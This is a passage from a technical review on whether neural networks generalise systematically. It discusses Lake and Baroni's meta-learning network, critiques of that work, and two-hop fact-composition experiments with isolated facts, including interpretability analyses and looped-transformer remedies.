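Lake and Baroni compared these participants with a transformer of about 1.4 million weights, trained by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language. For each one, it received example instructions with their translations and had to translate a new instruction. This trained it to work out unfamiliar languages from examples, and its weights stayed fixed during the test.

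In the most systematic run, the network got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, close to the human figure. This is partly by design, because some of the training answers deliberately included the kinds of errors people make, at about the human rate.

The participants had two advantages over a network tested on Nora. They had long experience with language, and they could see the 14 examples while they answered, whereas the network has to rely on memory.

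### From a drop to "not systematic"

A gap that remains after the corrections is evidence that the network does not generalise systematically only if four premises hold:

1. The network knows the entity's fact and can do the task.
2. The answer follows from the training data.
3. The held-out questions are otherwise like the baseline questions.
4. The intended answer is the only reasonable one.

The corrected ceiling deals with the first premise only if the experimenter has measured how well the network learned the parts. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reran a network that Lake and Baroni had trained on 200 invented languages. In the worst case, it got only 41% of the instructions right. It had confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice", so the network could have worked out the difference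 only by reasoning from the other examples. This was a failure to learn a word, and the errors it caused in longer instructions are not evidence of a separate failure to combine words.

The second premise is the fairness condition of Geiger and colleagues, which the worked example meets by design. The third premise is harder to satisfy fully, because length, word order and phrasing may differ between the two sets of questions. Even in the worked example, Jarn occurs in fewer training examples than Besk, who has seven trained tasks. The experimenter can correct this imbalance by repeating the statement of Jarn's code.

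The fourth premise fails more often than one might expect. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested Lake and Baroni's network on instructions of the form "A surround B after B thrice", where A and B are colour words. The network gave the intended answer in 46% of cases. In another 24%, its answer fitted a different grouping of the words, which the rules of the language exclude but the examples do not obviously rule out. Accuracy is 46% or 70%, depending on whether the second reading counts as correct.

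Lake and colleagues found that people also disagree on some of these questions. In a second experiment, they told participants what one word meant and asked them to guess the meaning of another. When every available colour already had a name, half of the responses reused a colour and the other half gave the new word a more complex meaning. An accuracy score for questions like these would mainly measure how often responses matched the experimenter's preferred answer.

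If all four premises hold, the conclusion applies to one trained network at one level of coverage. It does not necessarily apply to the network's design, because Patel and colleagues made a failing design succeed by adding verbs to its training data. Lake and Baroni got a similar result by changing the training method. Averaged over five runs, the same transformer design's error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. But the meta-learning also showed the network which words are interchangeable, by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type during training.

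### From no drop to "systematic"

The opposite inference, from a small gap to systematic generalisation, requires more. One well-made set of questions can show that a network fails on some combinations, but a claim that it is systematic covers every combination of a certain kind. To support that claim, the held-out combinations must have been absent from training, the network must have no other way to reach the right answers, and the questions must be a fair sample of the combinations the claim covers. A test of what Hadley calls weak systematicity also cannot support a claim of strong systematicity.

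Lake and Baroni used only ten test instructions, a limitation that is easy to overlook. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced them with 100 random instructions from the same language, left the examples unchanged, and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the 100 correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. It handled "B surround B after B thrice" but often failed when the first word was a different colour.

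Accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. On the "A surround B after B thrice" instructions, it ranged from 16% when B meant yellow to 62% when B meant green. Shuffling the order of the examples raised these figures to 41% and 73%. An experimenter who happened to hold out green and use a favourable order would have drawn a very different conclusion from one who held out yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice". The network could learn words that repeat a colour between two and eight times, though it did worse as the number rose. It failed on one and nine repetitions, both just outside its training range. A version trained without any words for four repetitions could not reliably learn such a word, even though it had trained on words for three and five.

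Woydt and colleagues raise a different doubt about what the original test required. They compared the 200 languages used for validation with the 100,000 used for training, ignoring which word had which meaning. In 179 of the 200, the same set of functions had occurred together in training. The network may have memorised these sets, so that it only needed to work out which word stood for which function.

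Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that their method does not extend to languages unlike those in its training, which is consistent with the failures on one and nine repetitions. The failures on random instructions from the same language are more damaging, because those instructions needed only rules that the network seemed to have learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make these errors, but they did not test anyone for comparison.

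### Behaviour, representations and architecture

Vegner and colleagues compare the difference between systematic representations and systematic behaviour to the one psychologists draw between competence and performance. A child may understand that hidden objects still exist and fail to show it because something distracts them. They distinguish three cases:

- The test can be passed without systematicity. Neither success nor failure is then good evidence about the network's representations. For example, some animals seemed to grasp whether the items in a set were the same or different, until psychologists found that they were responding to how varied the set was.
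- The test requires systematicity and the network passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations, but confirming this means looking inside the network. If it turned out to have none, that would answer their challenge.
- The test requires systematicity and the network fails. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them.

Vegner and colleagues cite an example, from Kobayashi and others, of a network that does not use information it has. Kobayashi and others trained a transformer on a task that required it to recombine hidden variables. They could read the variables from the network's internal states, yet it failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the variables directly as input. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that a network never stored Nora's year in a usable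 form or that it stored the year but does not pass it on to the decade task.

In 1990, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that a theory of the mind must explain why systematicity is always present, so proof of systematic representations in one network would not have satisfied them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts their objection that someone can wire a network to be systematic or unsystematic, and that the basic theory of networks is "absolutely indifferent" between the two.

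Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store them as a list, which might be the most efficient method for such a small language, and it would behave perfectly systematically. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the list does not explain why none of them has only three. Building the sentences from *a*, *b* and *R* does explain it, because a mind that can combine those parts can build all four.

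Critics have replied that this demand is too strong. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports a similar objection from Hadley, who noted that a programmer can build an unsystematic symbolic system. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but answer that such a system needs extra rules, for instance one that allows *a* only in first place. Symbolic systems, unlike networks, are therefore systematic by default.

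Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, attacked Fodor and Pylyshyn's original 1988 argument on different grounds. The argument makes no exception for networks that implement a symbolic system, so if it worked, it would prove that even those cannot be systematic, though everyone in the debate agrees that they can be. Chalmers traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example, a network in which a single unit represents each concept. When many units represent a concept together, its representation can change with its role in a sentence, so the network can distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John". Chalmers conceded that this makes systematicity possible but does not guarantee it.

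Experiments can measure how strongly a network's design and training favour systematic solutions, but they cannot settle what a theory of the mind must explain. The relevant figure is the share of runs that reach the ceiling across many seeds, training sets and choices of held-out combination. If almost every run succeeds, even with low coverage and little variety, something in the design or training favours systematic solutions. Lake and Baroni attribute their network's success to training, describing its systematicity as acquired from data rather than as a property of the transformer. Systematicity acquired this way would not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, even if the network had passed all of Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests.

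## Experiments on entities known only from single statements

In the worked example, the training data include Jarn's code but no questions that depend on it. Several groups have run experiments that treat thousands of facts or people the same way. They train a network on plain statements about these facts or people, then test whether it can use those statements in ways it has practised only on others.

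### Biographies for everyone, questions about half

Some of these experiments build on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which state a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city in one sentence each. In the simplest test, they pretrained a transformer on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half.

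Rewording and reordering both contributed to the rise in accuracy from 9.7% with one biography per person to over 96% with five reworded and shuffled ones. Five differently worded biographies with the sentences in the same order gave 41%, and one wording with the sentences in five random orders gave 70%. Order matters because a network that always reads the employer after the birth date, university and major can learn to predict the employer from those facts, whereas the question supplies only the name. In the unvaried biographies, the birth date always came straight after the name, and it was the one fact the network recalled fairly often (33%).

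A larger network, with 682 million weights, did not help. After 1,350 passes through the unvaried biographies, it could recite them but answered almost no questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. Training on biographies and questions together, rather than one after the other, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li also added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies were unchanged, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from WikiBook did not have this effect. A low score on some entities may therefore reflect how the training data present others, as with the extra verbs that helped networks use "jump".

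### Chaining two facts

Suppose a network is trained on the statements that Omar's friend is Nora Velt and that Nora was born in 1962. "In what year was Omar's friend born?" is a *two-step question*, which papers usually call a two-hop question, because the network has to find the friend and then the friend's birth year. Nora is the *bridge entity*, which the question never names.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers can learn to do this without writing down the bridge entity. They made up 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 facts, each linking it to another entity chosen at random. They randomly divided the 40,000 facts into *composed facts* (95%), which occur in training both as statements and inside two-step examples, and *isolated facts* (5%), which occur only as statements. Papers call the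 two groups "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

The transformer had eight layers and was trained from scratch. In the main experiment, it trained on every statement and on about 274,000 two-step examples, or 7.2 per composed fact. Each example uses one fact for the first step and another for the second, so on average each composed fact was used about seven times for each step. The test used new two-step questions, some chaining composed facts and others chaining isolated ones.

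After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of the training examples right, but its accuracy on new questions about composed facts had never exceeded 9.2%. When Wang and colleagues kept training, this accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit the training data. Accuracy on the questions that chained isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

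### Delayed generalisation

*Delayed generalisation*, or "grokking", is success on unseen cases long after a network has memorised its training data. Wang and colleagues explain it by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything stores 38,000 composed facts and about 274,000 two-step answers. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. Networks learn to memorise faster than they learn to chain facts, but training also penalises large weights, which gradually favours chaining because it requires less storage.

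Three of their results fit this explanation:

- With 18 two-step examples per composed fact, memorising costs much more, and the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.
- Adding entities while keeping the ratio of examples to facts constant did not change the pattern, so the amount of data alone does not determine the delay.
- A stronger penalty on large weights shortened the delay.

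Larger networks needed fewer steps but behaved in the same way. Giving each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, lengthened the delay.

Networks can also take a long time to learn the facts themselves. *How do language models learn facts?* describes networks trained on invented biographies that first learned how common each answer was, then went through a long period in which they could not recall facts about any individual. This period grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Before interpreting a failure on isolated facts, an experimenter therefore needs to track recall of those facts, to see whether the network has learned them, and accuracy on new questions about composed facts, to see whether it has learned to chain.

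### Comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of network can use isolated facts in a different task. They gave each of 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 on each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to say whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. This time 10% of the facts were isolated. Generalisation was again delayed, but it extended to comparisons between isolated facts.

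Both tasks combine two stored facts. A comparison uses both facts in the same way, and the network can look them up at the same time, but in a two-step question it must find the friend before it can look up the birth year.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out the statements of the isolated facts. Training instead included some comparisons between entities whose values were stated and entities whose values were not. On test comparisons between two entities with unstated values, the network got 99.3% right, where guessing gives 33.3%. It had inferred most of the missing values from the training comparisons, although it was not trained to do so. These entities were far from isolated, since they occurred in many comparisons, but the result shows how much a network can infer about an entity from examples of its use.

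Allen-Zhu and Li got much worse results on comparisons. They gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. Their network could name the major of 98% of people. After fine-tuning on comparisons among 50,000 people, it answered 53.9% of comparisons among the other people correctly, compared with 50.5% for guessing. For birth months, accuracy was 85.6%, against 54.2% for guessing. A network that wrote out both majors before answering was 99.6% accurate, so neither recalling the majors nor ranking them was the problem.

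Several differences could explain why Wang and colleagues' network did better. It learned the statements and comparisons together from scratch, and its training continued long after it had memorised the training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li adjusted a small number of added weights in a pretrained network. It also ranked 20 possible values instead of 100. Neither study tested these differences separately, so success on comparisons with isolated facts may depend on the training procedure as well as the task.

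### Which step uses the isolated fact

Wang and colleagues' two-step test questions chained either two composed facts or two isolated ones. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same dataset and added mixed questions, which chained one of each. In the example about Omar, the first step uses the fact that Omar's friend is Nora, and the second uses the fact that Nora was born in 1962.

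| Omar's friend | Nora's birth year | Result on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | Succeeds after a delay |
| Isolated | Composed | Succeeds after a longer delay |
| Composed | Isolated | Fails throughout |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails throughout |

The network first memorised its training data, then learned to chain composed facts in new pairs, and much later learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the first step. Ye and colleagues trained some networks for up to three weeks to observe this last phase. The networks never learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the second step.

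In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a similar experiment. Accuracy was near chance whenever the second step used an isolated fact. Ye and colleagues extended their own test to three-step questions. Of the question types with an isolated fact, the network learned to answer only those that used it in the first step and had composed facts in the other two.

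These results leave open which difference between composed and isolated facts matters. Appearing in any two-step example might be enough, or a fact might have to appear in the second step. To find out, Ye and colleagues chose some composed facts and removed every training example that used them in the second step, but kept examples that used them in the first. Suppose one chosen fact is that Nora's friend is Ida, and Omar's friend is Nora. The network could train on "the birth year of Nora's friend", which uses the chosen fact in the first step, but not on "the friend of Omar's friend", which uses it in the second.

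The network then failed on the test questions that used the selected facts in the second step, but its accuracy on all other questions was unchanged. The outcome was the same whether or not training also stated the facts on their own. In a related analysis, the more often a fact occurred as a second step in training, the sooner the network learned to use it there.

This resembles Hadley's strong systematicity, where a learner has to use a word in a grammatical position where it never occurred in training. The network had learned the rule for chaining, since it could chain other facts. It had also learned the selected facts and used them in the first step of other questions, but it could not use them in the second step.

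When Ye and colleagues trained a network on two-step examples without any plain statements, it still learned to chain composed facts in new pairs, though much later. A network could therefore learn to use Nora's birth year in two-step questions without ever reading a sentence that gives it. But when they removed the statements of the composed facts and kept those of the isolated ones, the network no longer succeeded on questions whose first step used an isolated fact. Its success on these questions also depended on the proportion of isolated facts. It succeeded when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were.

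### People who never appear in a two-step sentence

The chaining experiments described so far used arbitrary symbols instead of sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) returned to Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They divided 100,000 invented people into two halves and gave each person a friend and an enemy from their own half.

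Karmim and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 124 million weights on five versions of each person's biography. The pretraining data also included two-step text about half of the people (the exposed group) but not about the other half (the unexposed group). The researchers then fine-tuned the network on single-fact and two-step questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining exposed people and all the unexposed ones.

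They tried nine formats for the extra pretraining text. Some were sentences that left out the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Others named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". Others put the same information in a database-like notation or mixed several styles, and one restated only single facts. These are the results for five of the formats and for a network without extra text:

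| Extra text about exposed people | Two-step accuracy, exposed | Two-step accuracy, unexposed | Single-fact accuracy, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that leave out the friend or enemy's name | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences that give the name | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Database notation without the name | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Database notation with the name | 2% | 2% | 37% |
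| Both notations, with and without the name | 76% | 1% | 82% |

In all nine formats, two-step accuracy for unexposed people was 1% or 2%. A different transformer design of the same size, modelled on Llama, gave the same result, as did networks with 354 million and 774 million weights. Karmim and colleagues tested these larger networks only without the extra text, so they did not test whether a larger network would benefit more from it.

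Low single-fact accuracy in some formats complicates the comparison. Two-step text made up 70% of each training batch in most formats, which left less room for the biographies, so the network forgot many facts about the unexposed people. If it recalls 40% of single facts and the two recalls are independent, it should answer about 16% of two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy was far lower. When Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which the network got both single facts right, two-step accuracy for unexposed people was zero in every format.

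Karmim and colleagues conclude that a network can answer two-step questions without writing out the intermediate step only if it has been exposed to two-step text. However, the success on exposed people is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems. Pretraining included two-step text about all the exposed people, including those in the test, so the network may have memorised that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford. This would explain why formats that always named the friend did not help, although they contained the same facts, and why accuracy on three-step questions was about 1% even for exposed people.

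If the network only memorised two-step answers, it may never have learned to chain facts, so its failure on unexposed people would not show that it could not apply a rule to them. Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues could rule this out because their networks succeeded on new pairs of composed facts. Karmim and colleagues' design has no equivalent check, and it did little to favour learning a rule over memorising. Each person has eight single facts and 16 two-step facts, a ratio of 2, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. Two-step facts made up 70% of each batch because a limited number of them were repeated. By Wang and colleagues' count of stored entries, chaining would need up to 16 entries per person and memorising 24, so memorising takes only slightly more storage.

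### Comparing the designs

The four main studies differ in what they isolate, which affects how well their results support each other:

| Study | What is isolated | Share isolated | Training data | Result on isolated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | People | 50% | Biographies and questions in English | Over 96% recall with varied biographies; poor on some comparisons |
| Wang and colleagues | Facts | 5% for chaining, 10% for comparison | Symbols | Zero for chaining; success for comparison |
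| Ye and colleagues | Facts, separately for each step | 5% in the main test | Symbols | Success only in the first step |
| Karmim and colleagues | People | 50% | Biographies, two-step text and questions in English | 1–2% for chaining |

When experimenters isolate facts, the entities remain familiar. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, an entity has 20 facts, of which on average one is isolated, so the network gets plenty of practice using the others. Its failure on the isolated fact therefore can't be due to an unfamiliar entity. When experimenters isolate people instead, a failure could be due to the unfamiliar person, the isolated fact or both.

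Isolating people, however, is closer to the case of a new entity such as Nora, about whom every fact is new. *DiscoLoop* (2026) does this with symbols, dividing the data into two separate networks of entities and training on the two-step questions from only one of them.

Karmim and colleagues' design also leaves out an informative case, unexposed people with exposed friends. Friends and enemies always come from the same half, so a question about an unexposed person uses isolated facts in both steps. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a network could eventually answer two-step questions about unexposed people with exposed friends, provided that it had learned to chain facts at all and that enough of the facts were composed.

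Wang and colleagues trained their network to predict only the final answer of each example, whereas language models, including Karmim and colleagues', learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to predict every token of an artificial corpus. A standard transformer still answered almost none of the two-step questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-step training examples, so the failure is not specific to training on answers alone.

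The agreement has limits. Most of the networks have 8 to 12 layers, and the largest, which Ye and colleagues trained, has 1.5 billion weights. That network reached the third phase, but its accuracy on questions whose first step used an isolated fact fluctuated widely. Karmim and colleagues used only two relations to link people, and they used five random seeds for fine-tuning and testing but did not repeat the pretraining with different seeds. All the two-step datasets consist of invented facts with few or no regularities, whereas facts in real text often come with hints, such as a name that suggests a person's nationality.

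Within those limits, there is strong evidence that a standard transformer can learn a fact, learn to chain facts, and still be unable to use that fact in the second step of a question. The evidence that the fact must appear in a two-step training example before the transformer can use it there is weaker. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found the usual near-zero accuracy on isolated facts in a smaller dataset of 200 entities. They then added a second copy of every fact, both composed and isolated, with a placeholder token in front to put the fact in the position of a question's second step. The network learned to answer the questions about isolated facts, although none of those facts had appeared in a two-step example.

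## Why isolated facts fail to combine inside a transformer

Wang and colleagues followed two-step questions through their network's eight layers to find out why it could not chain isolated facts. The question about the birth year of Omar's friend, Nora Velt, has three tokens: *Omar*, *friend* and *birth year*. At each token the network keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. It produces the answer from the last token's state after layer 8.

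A token's state can draw on that token and the ones before it, but not on later ones. At *friend*, the network has both halves of the first step, so it can look up Nora there. At *birth year*, it cannot start the second step until it has found Nora. In Wang and colleagues' network, the lower layers finished the first step by layer 5, and up to that point nothing about Omar had reached the *birth year* token. The upper layers, 6 to 8, then brought Nora and *birth year* together and looked up 1962. The table shows what the states stand for in this question, and in the plain statement of Nora's birth year:

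| | *friend* in "Omar, friend, birth year" | *birth year* in "Omar, friend, birth year" | *birth year* in "Nora, birth year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | friend | birth year | birth year |
| After layer 5 | Nora | birth year | 1962 |
| After layer 8 | (no longer needed) | 1962 | 1962 |

The last column shows why learning the statement does not help. There the lower layers can find 1962 on their own, because Nora is in the input. But each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in the lower layers. To use Nora's birth year in a second step, the network needs another copy of it in the upper layers. Training creates that copy for facts that serve as second steps in the two-step examples, because the network would get those examples wrong without it. For an isolated fact, the lower copy is enough to answer every training example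 that uses it, and the penalty on large weights discourages storing a second one.

This explains the accuracy patterns in the two-step experiments. The network can use an isolated fact in the first step, which happens where it stores every stated fact, but not in the second. It also explains why comparisons succeed. The network looks up both values in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. The upper layers only have to compare the values, which they learned to do from examples about other people.

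### Looking inside the network

Accuracy alone cannot confirm an account of what happens in the middle layers, so Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine internal states. One of them, the *logit lens*, takes the state after a middle layer, such as layer 5, and applies the network's final step, which turns a state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *Nora* gets the highest score, the state contains Nora in a form that the final step can read.

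*Patching* copies an internal state from one run of the network into another to see what that state causes. Wang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a question and record its states and its answer.
2. Change one token, such as *friend* to *boss*, so that the answer changes, and record the states again.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace one state with its counterpart from the changed run.

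The share of questions on which the answer changes in the third step measures how much the answer depends on that state.

They applied both methods to 300 training questions at different points in training. When the network had only just memorised its training data, the logit lens already found Nora at the *friend* token in layer 5, but replacing that state rarely changed the answer. The network was probably getting 1962 from the three tokens without going through Nora. The state's influence on the answer grew greatly during the long period of delayed generalisation, which suggests that the upper layers were learning the second step. For questions made of isolated facts, the network also completed the first step, with the right friend and the right relation in its layer-5 states, but failed at the second.

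### Readable but not usable

Wang and colleagues' form of patching shows that a state matters, but not what it stands for. Ye and colleagues therefore moved states between unrelated questions. Suppose that while the network answers a question about the employer of Lena's boss, the experimenter replaces the state at *boss* with the state at *friend* from the question about Omar. If the network now gives Nora's employer, the state stands for Nora in a form the network can use in other questions. This worked mainly at the first relation token in the middle layers, and almost never while the network was still memorising.

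Ye and colleagues then compared this with what the logit lens could read. The table gives the share of cases in which it found the bridge entity in layer 5, depending on whether the first step used a composed or an isolated fact:

| Phase of training | New two-step questions answered | Readable, composed first step | Readable, isolated first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
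| Composed facts generalise | Both steps composed | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Isolated first steps generalise | Also isolated first step, composed second | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In the memorisation phase, the bridge entity was decodable 92% of the time, but the network could not use it to answer new questions. In the middle phase, the network failed on questions with an isolated first step, although the bridge entity was decodable in 81% of them. A more lenient test, which put the state into another question and let the remaining layers process it before decoding, raised that figure to 98.6%. Ye and colleagues conclude that being able to decode an entity does not show that the network uses it.

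The reverse can also happen. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left out the statements of all the composed facts but kept the two-step examples that use them. Early in training, the network could still complete some of the missing statements, so its states for the bridge entities were readable. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on new two-step questions continued to rise. The network may therefore be using a bridge entity even when the logit lens finds none.

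Ye and colleagues found that the similarity of the network's states for an entity across questions predicts success better. If Omar's friend and Lena's boss are both Nora, for example, the two questions produce two states for Nora. The researchers measured similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. As the states from composed facts became more similar, the network began to answer new questions about composed facts. Much later, the states from isolated facts became similar to them too, and the network began to answer questions whose first step used an isolated fact. Similar states alone are not enough. In a network with 1.5 billion weights, the states from composed facts became similar well before accuracy rose, because the network still had to learn the second step.

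Zhang and colleagues found the same order of events by replacing the state for Nora in a two-step question with the state from a plain statement about someone else whose friend or boss is Nora. The replacement worked first for composed facts and later for isolated ones, and its success rose with accuracy on the corresponding questions. Replacing the state with random noise ruined the answers, so the network was using it.

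Studies disagree about the layer at which a network recovers the bridge entity from an isolated fact. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that an eight-layer network did so only at layer 7 or later, which left too few layers for the second step. Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 5. Training time may account for some of the difference, since Ye and colleagues' figures for isolated facts rose during training. But late recovery cannot be the main problem, because the network also fails on questions with a composed first step and an isolated second step, where it finds the bridge entity in time.

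### Why isolated first steps succeed

Ye and colleagues argue that a network that succeeds with an isolated first step "cheats" rather than applying a general rule. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at *friend* in "Omar, friend" is the same whether the phrase begins a statement or a two-step question. Training on the statement that Omar's friend is Nora therefore also shapes the state used in the two-step question. Statements about other people whose friend or boss is Nora shape their states in the same way, so all these states become similar. The upper layers have learned to work with these states from composed facts, so they can also handle a similar state from an isolated fact.

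This argument fits the earlier findings that the success disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the statements of the composed facts, and when half or more of the facts were isolated. In another experiment, they removed the statements of some composed facts but kept the two-step examples that used them. The network could still complete the missing statements, and it learned to do so at the same time as it learned to answer new two-step questions, so statements and questions seem to share the same internal states.

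It may be too strong to say that the network "cheats", because any general rule would have to represent Nora in the same way however a question leads to her. But the network had no such rule for the second step, where statements and questions begin with different tokens, and its success on the first step depended on how many other facts were composed. This is a weaker ability than being able to chain any two facts it knows.

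The worked example has the more favourable arrangement. To say whether Jarn's code is odd or even, the network has to recall that the code is 8, an isolated fact, and then classify 8 as even, a step it has practised on anchors with the same code. The upper layers therefore already hold the information needed for the second step. If Ye and colleagues' account carries over, the network's answers about Jarn depend on whether it represents Jarn's code in the same way as an anchor's, which depends partly on how many of the entities are anchors.

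### What the upper layers learn from a statement

Wang and colleagues inferred from the network's structure that the upper layers have no copy of isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues tested what those layers learn when the network trains on a statement. If the lower layers have already found 1962, the upper layers only need to convert it into the output's form, which should be the same simple operation for every fact.

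For single facts, they fitted a linear map from the state at the relation token after each layer to the final state. Each map is a single table of multipliers that has to work for every fact, and they tested it on facts not used to fit it. From layer 5 onwards the predictions were almost perfect, so the upper layers did little more than pass the answer through. For two-step questions, the same method worked much less well at layer 5 and improved gradually in later layers, because at layer 5 the network had not yet combined Nora with *birth year*.

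A good linear fit shows that the upper layers could be passing the answer through, but not that they ignore the entity. A second experiment tested directly whether they do. For the statement "Nora, birth year", Zhang and colleagues blocked the *birth year* token from reading the *Nora* token in three neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy fell greatly when they did this in the lower layers, but only slightly in layers 6 to 8. For two-step questions, they blocked the last token from reading the *friend* token, where the state for Nora forms. Blocking this in the lower layers barely changed accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy close to zero.

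Training on statements therefore doesn't require the upper layers to read the entity, so they don't learn to use it to look anything up. This is why a network can train on the fact about Nora thousands of times without learning to use it in a second step.

### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If this account is right, giving the upper layers access to the isolated facts should fix the failure without any two-step examples that use them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking a fully trained network and training only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal states (for example, one for Nora and one for *birth year*) instead of as tokens. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the network's existing abilities. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second step, which had stayed near chance through 3.5 million steps of ordinary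 training, rose substantially within 7,750 training steps.

The form of the input also matters. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues fed the ordinary input embeddings of all the facts into the fifth layer during training from scratch. Accuracy was nearly 100% when only the second step was isolated but about 4% when both steps were. The extra training also lowered accuracy on questions with an isolated first step from over 80% to about 6%. Training the lower and upper halves separately on the statements brought it back up to 25%.

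The other way to give the upper layers access is to use the same weights for both steps. Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four layers and the last four, and their network learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than it learned to chain composed ones. Kohli and colleagues studied this design, known as a looped transformer, in more detail. They used a dataset of the same size, with 2,000 entities and 5% of the facts isolated, and ran a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times on each input.

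When the block runs only once, it is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to chain isolated facts. When it ran twice, it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and when it ran four times, it needed only about 2,000. Extra computation does not explain the difference. An ordinary eight-layer transformer performs as many layer operations as the four-layer block run twice and has twice as many layers' worth of weights, but its accuracy on isolated facts stayed at zero however long it trained. As before, the looped networks first memorised the training data, then succeeded on composed facts, and only then on isolated ones.

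Zhang and colleagues' looped network got 97% of questions right when only the second step was isolated and 84% when both were. On real facts from Wikidata5M, a large database, written as sentences, it scored 79% and 66%, which suggests that the remedy is not limited to artificial symbols. That matters because Karmim and colleagues' failures with English biographies may have had a different cause.

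Sharing weights makes the same stored facts available at every step, but the result of one step may still not be in the form the next step needs to look them up. *DiscoLoop* uses a harder test, in which half of the 1,000 entities never occur in a two-step example. A looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the entities that did occur in such examples, but only 8.3% about those that did not. In both groups, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 after the first pass. But the state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that entity's input embedding, the form in which the same layers had learned to look up facts about it.

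The researchers then replaced part of this state between the two passes, without retraining, with the input embedding of whichever entity the logit lens ranked first. Replacing 10% raised accuracy on isolated entities from 8.3% to 25.9%, and replacing about half brought both groups close to 100%. The network had failed because the bridge entity was in the wrong form, even though both it and the facts had been available.

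The looped networks of Kohli and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues probably did better without this repair because both studies isolated only 5% of the facts, so every entity had many chances to serve as a bridge during training. In *DiscoLoop*, the isolated entities never served as bridges during training. *DiscoLoop* also used only 2 two-step examples per composed fact, compared with 7.2 in the other two studies.

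Venuto and Venuto changed the training data and left the ordinary eight-layer transformer as it was. Their extra copy of every fact, with a placeholder token in front, puts *Nora* and *birth year* where the bridge and second relation would be in a two-step question. Three further experiments, on the same 200 entities, removed parts of this remedy:

- With placeholder copies of the isolated facts only, the network did not learn to chain isolated facts.
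- With placeholder copies of all the composed facts but only some of the isolated ones, it partly succeeded.
- Without the two-step examples, it could not answer two-step questions about either kind of fact.

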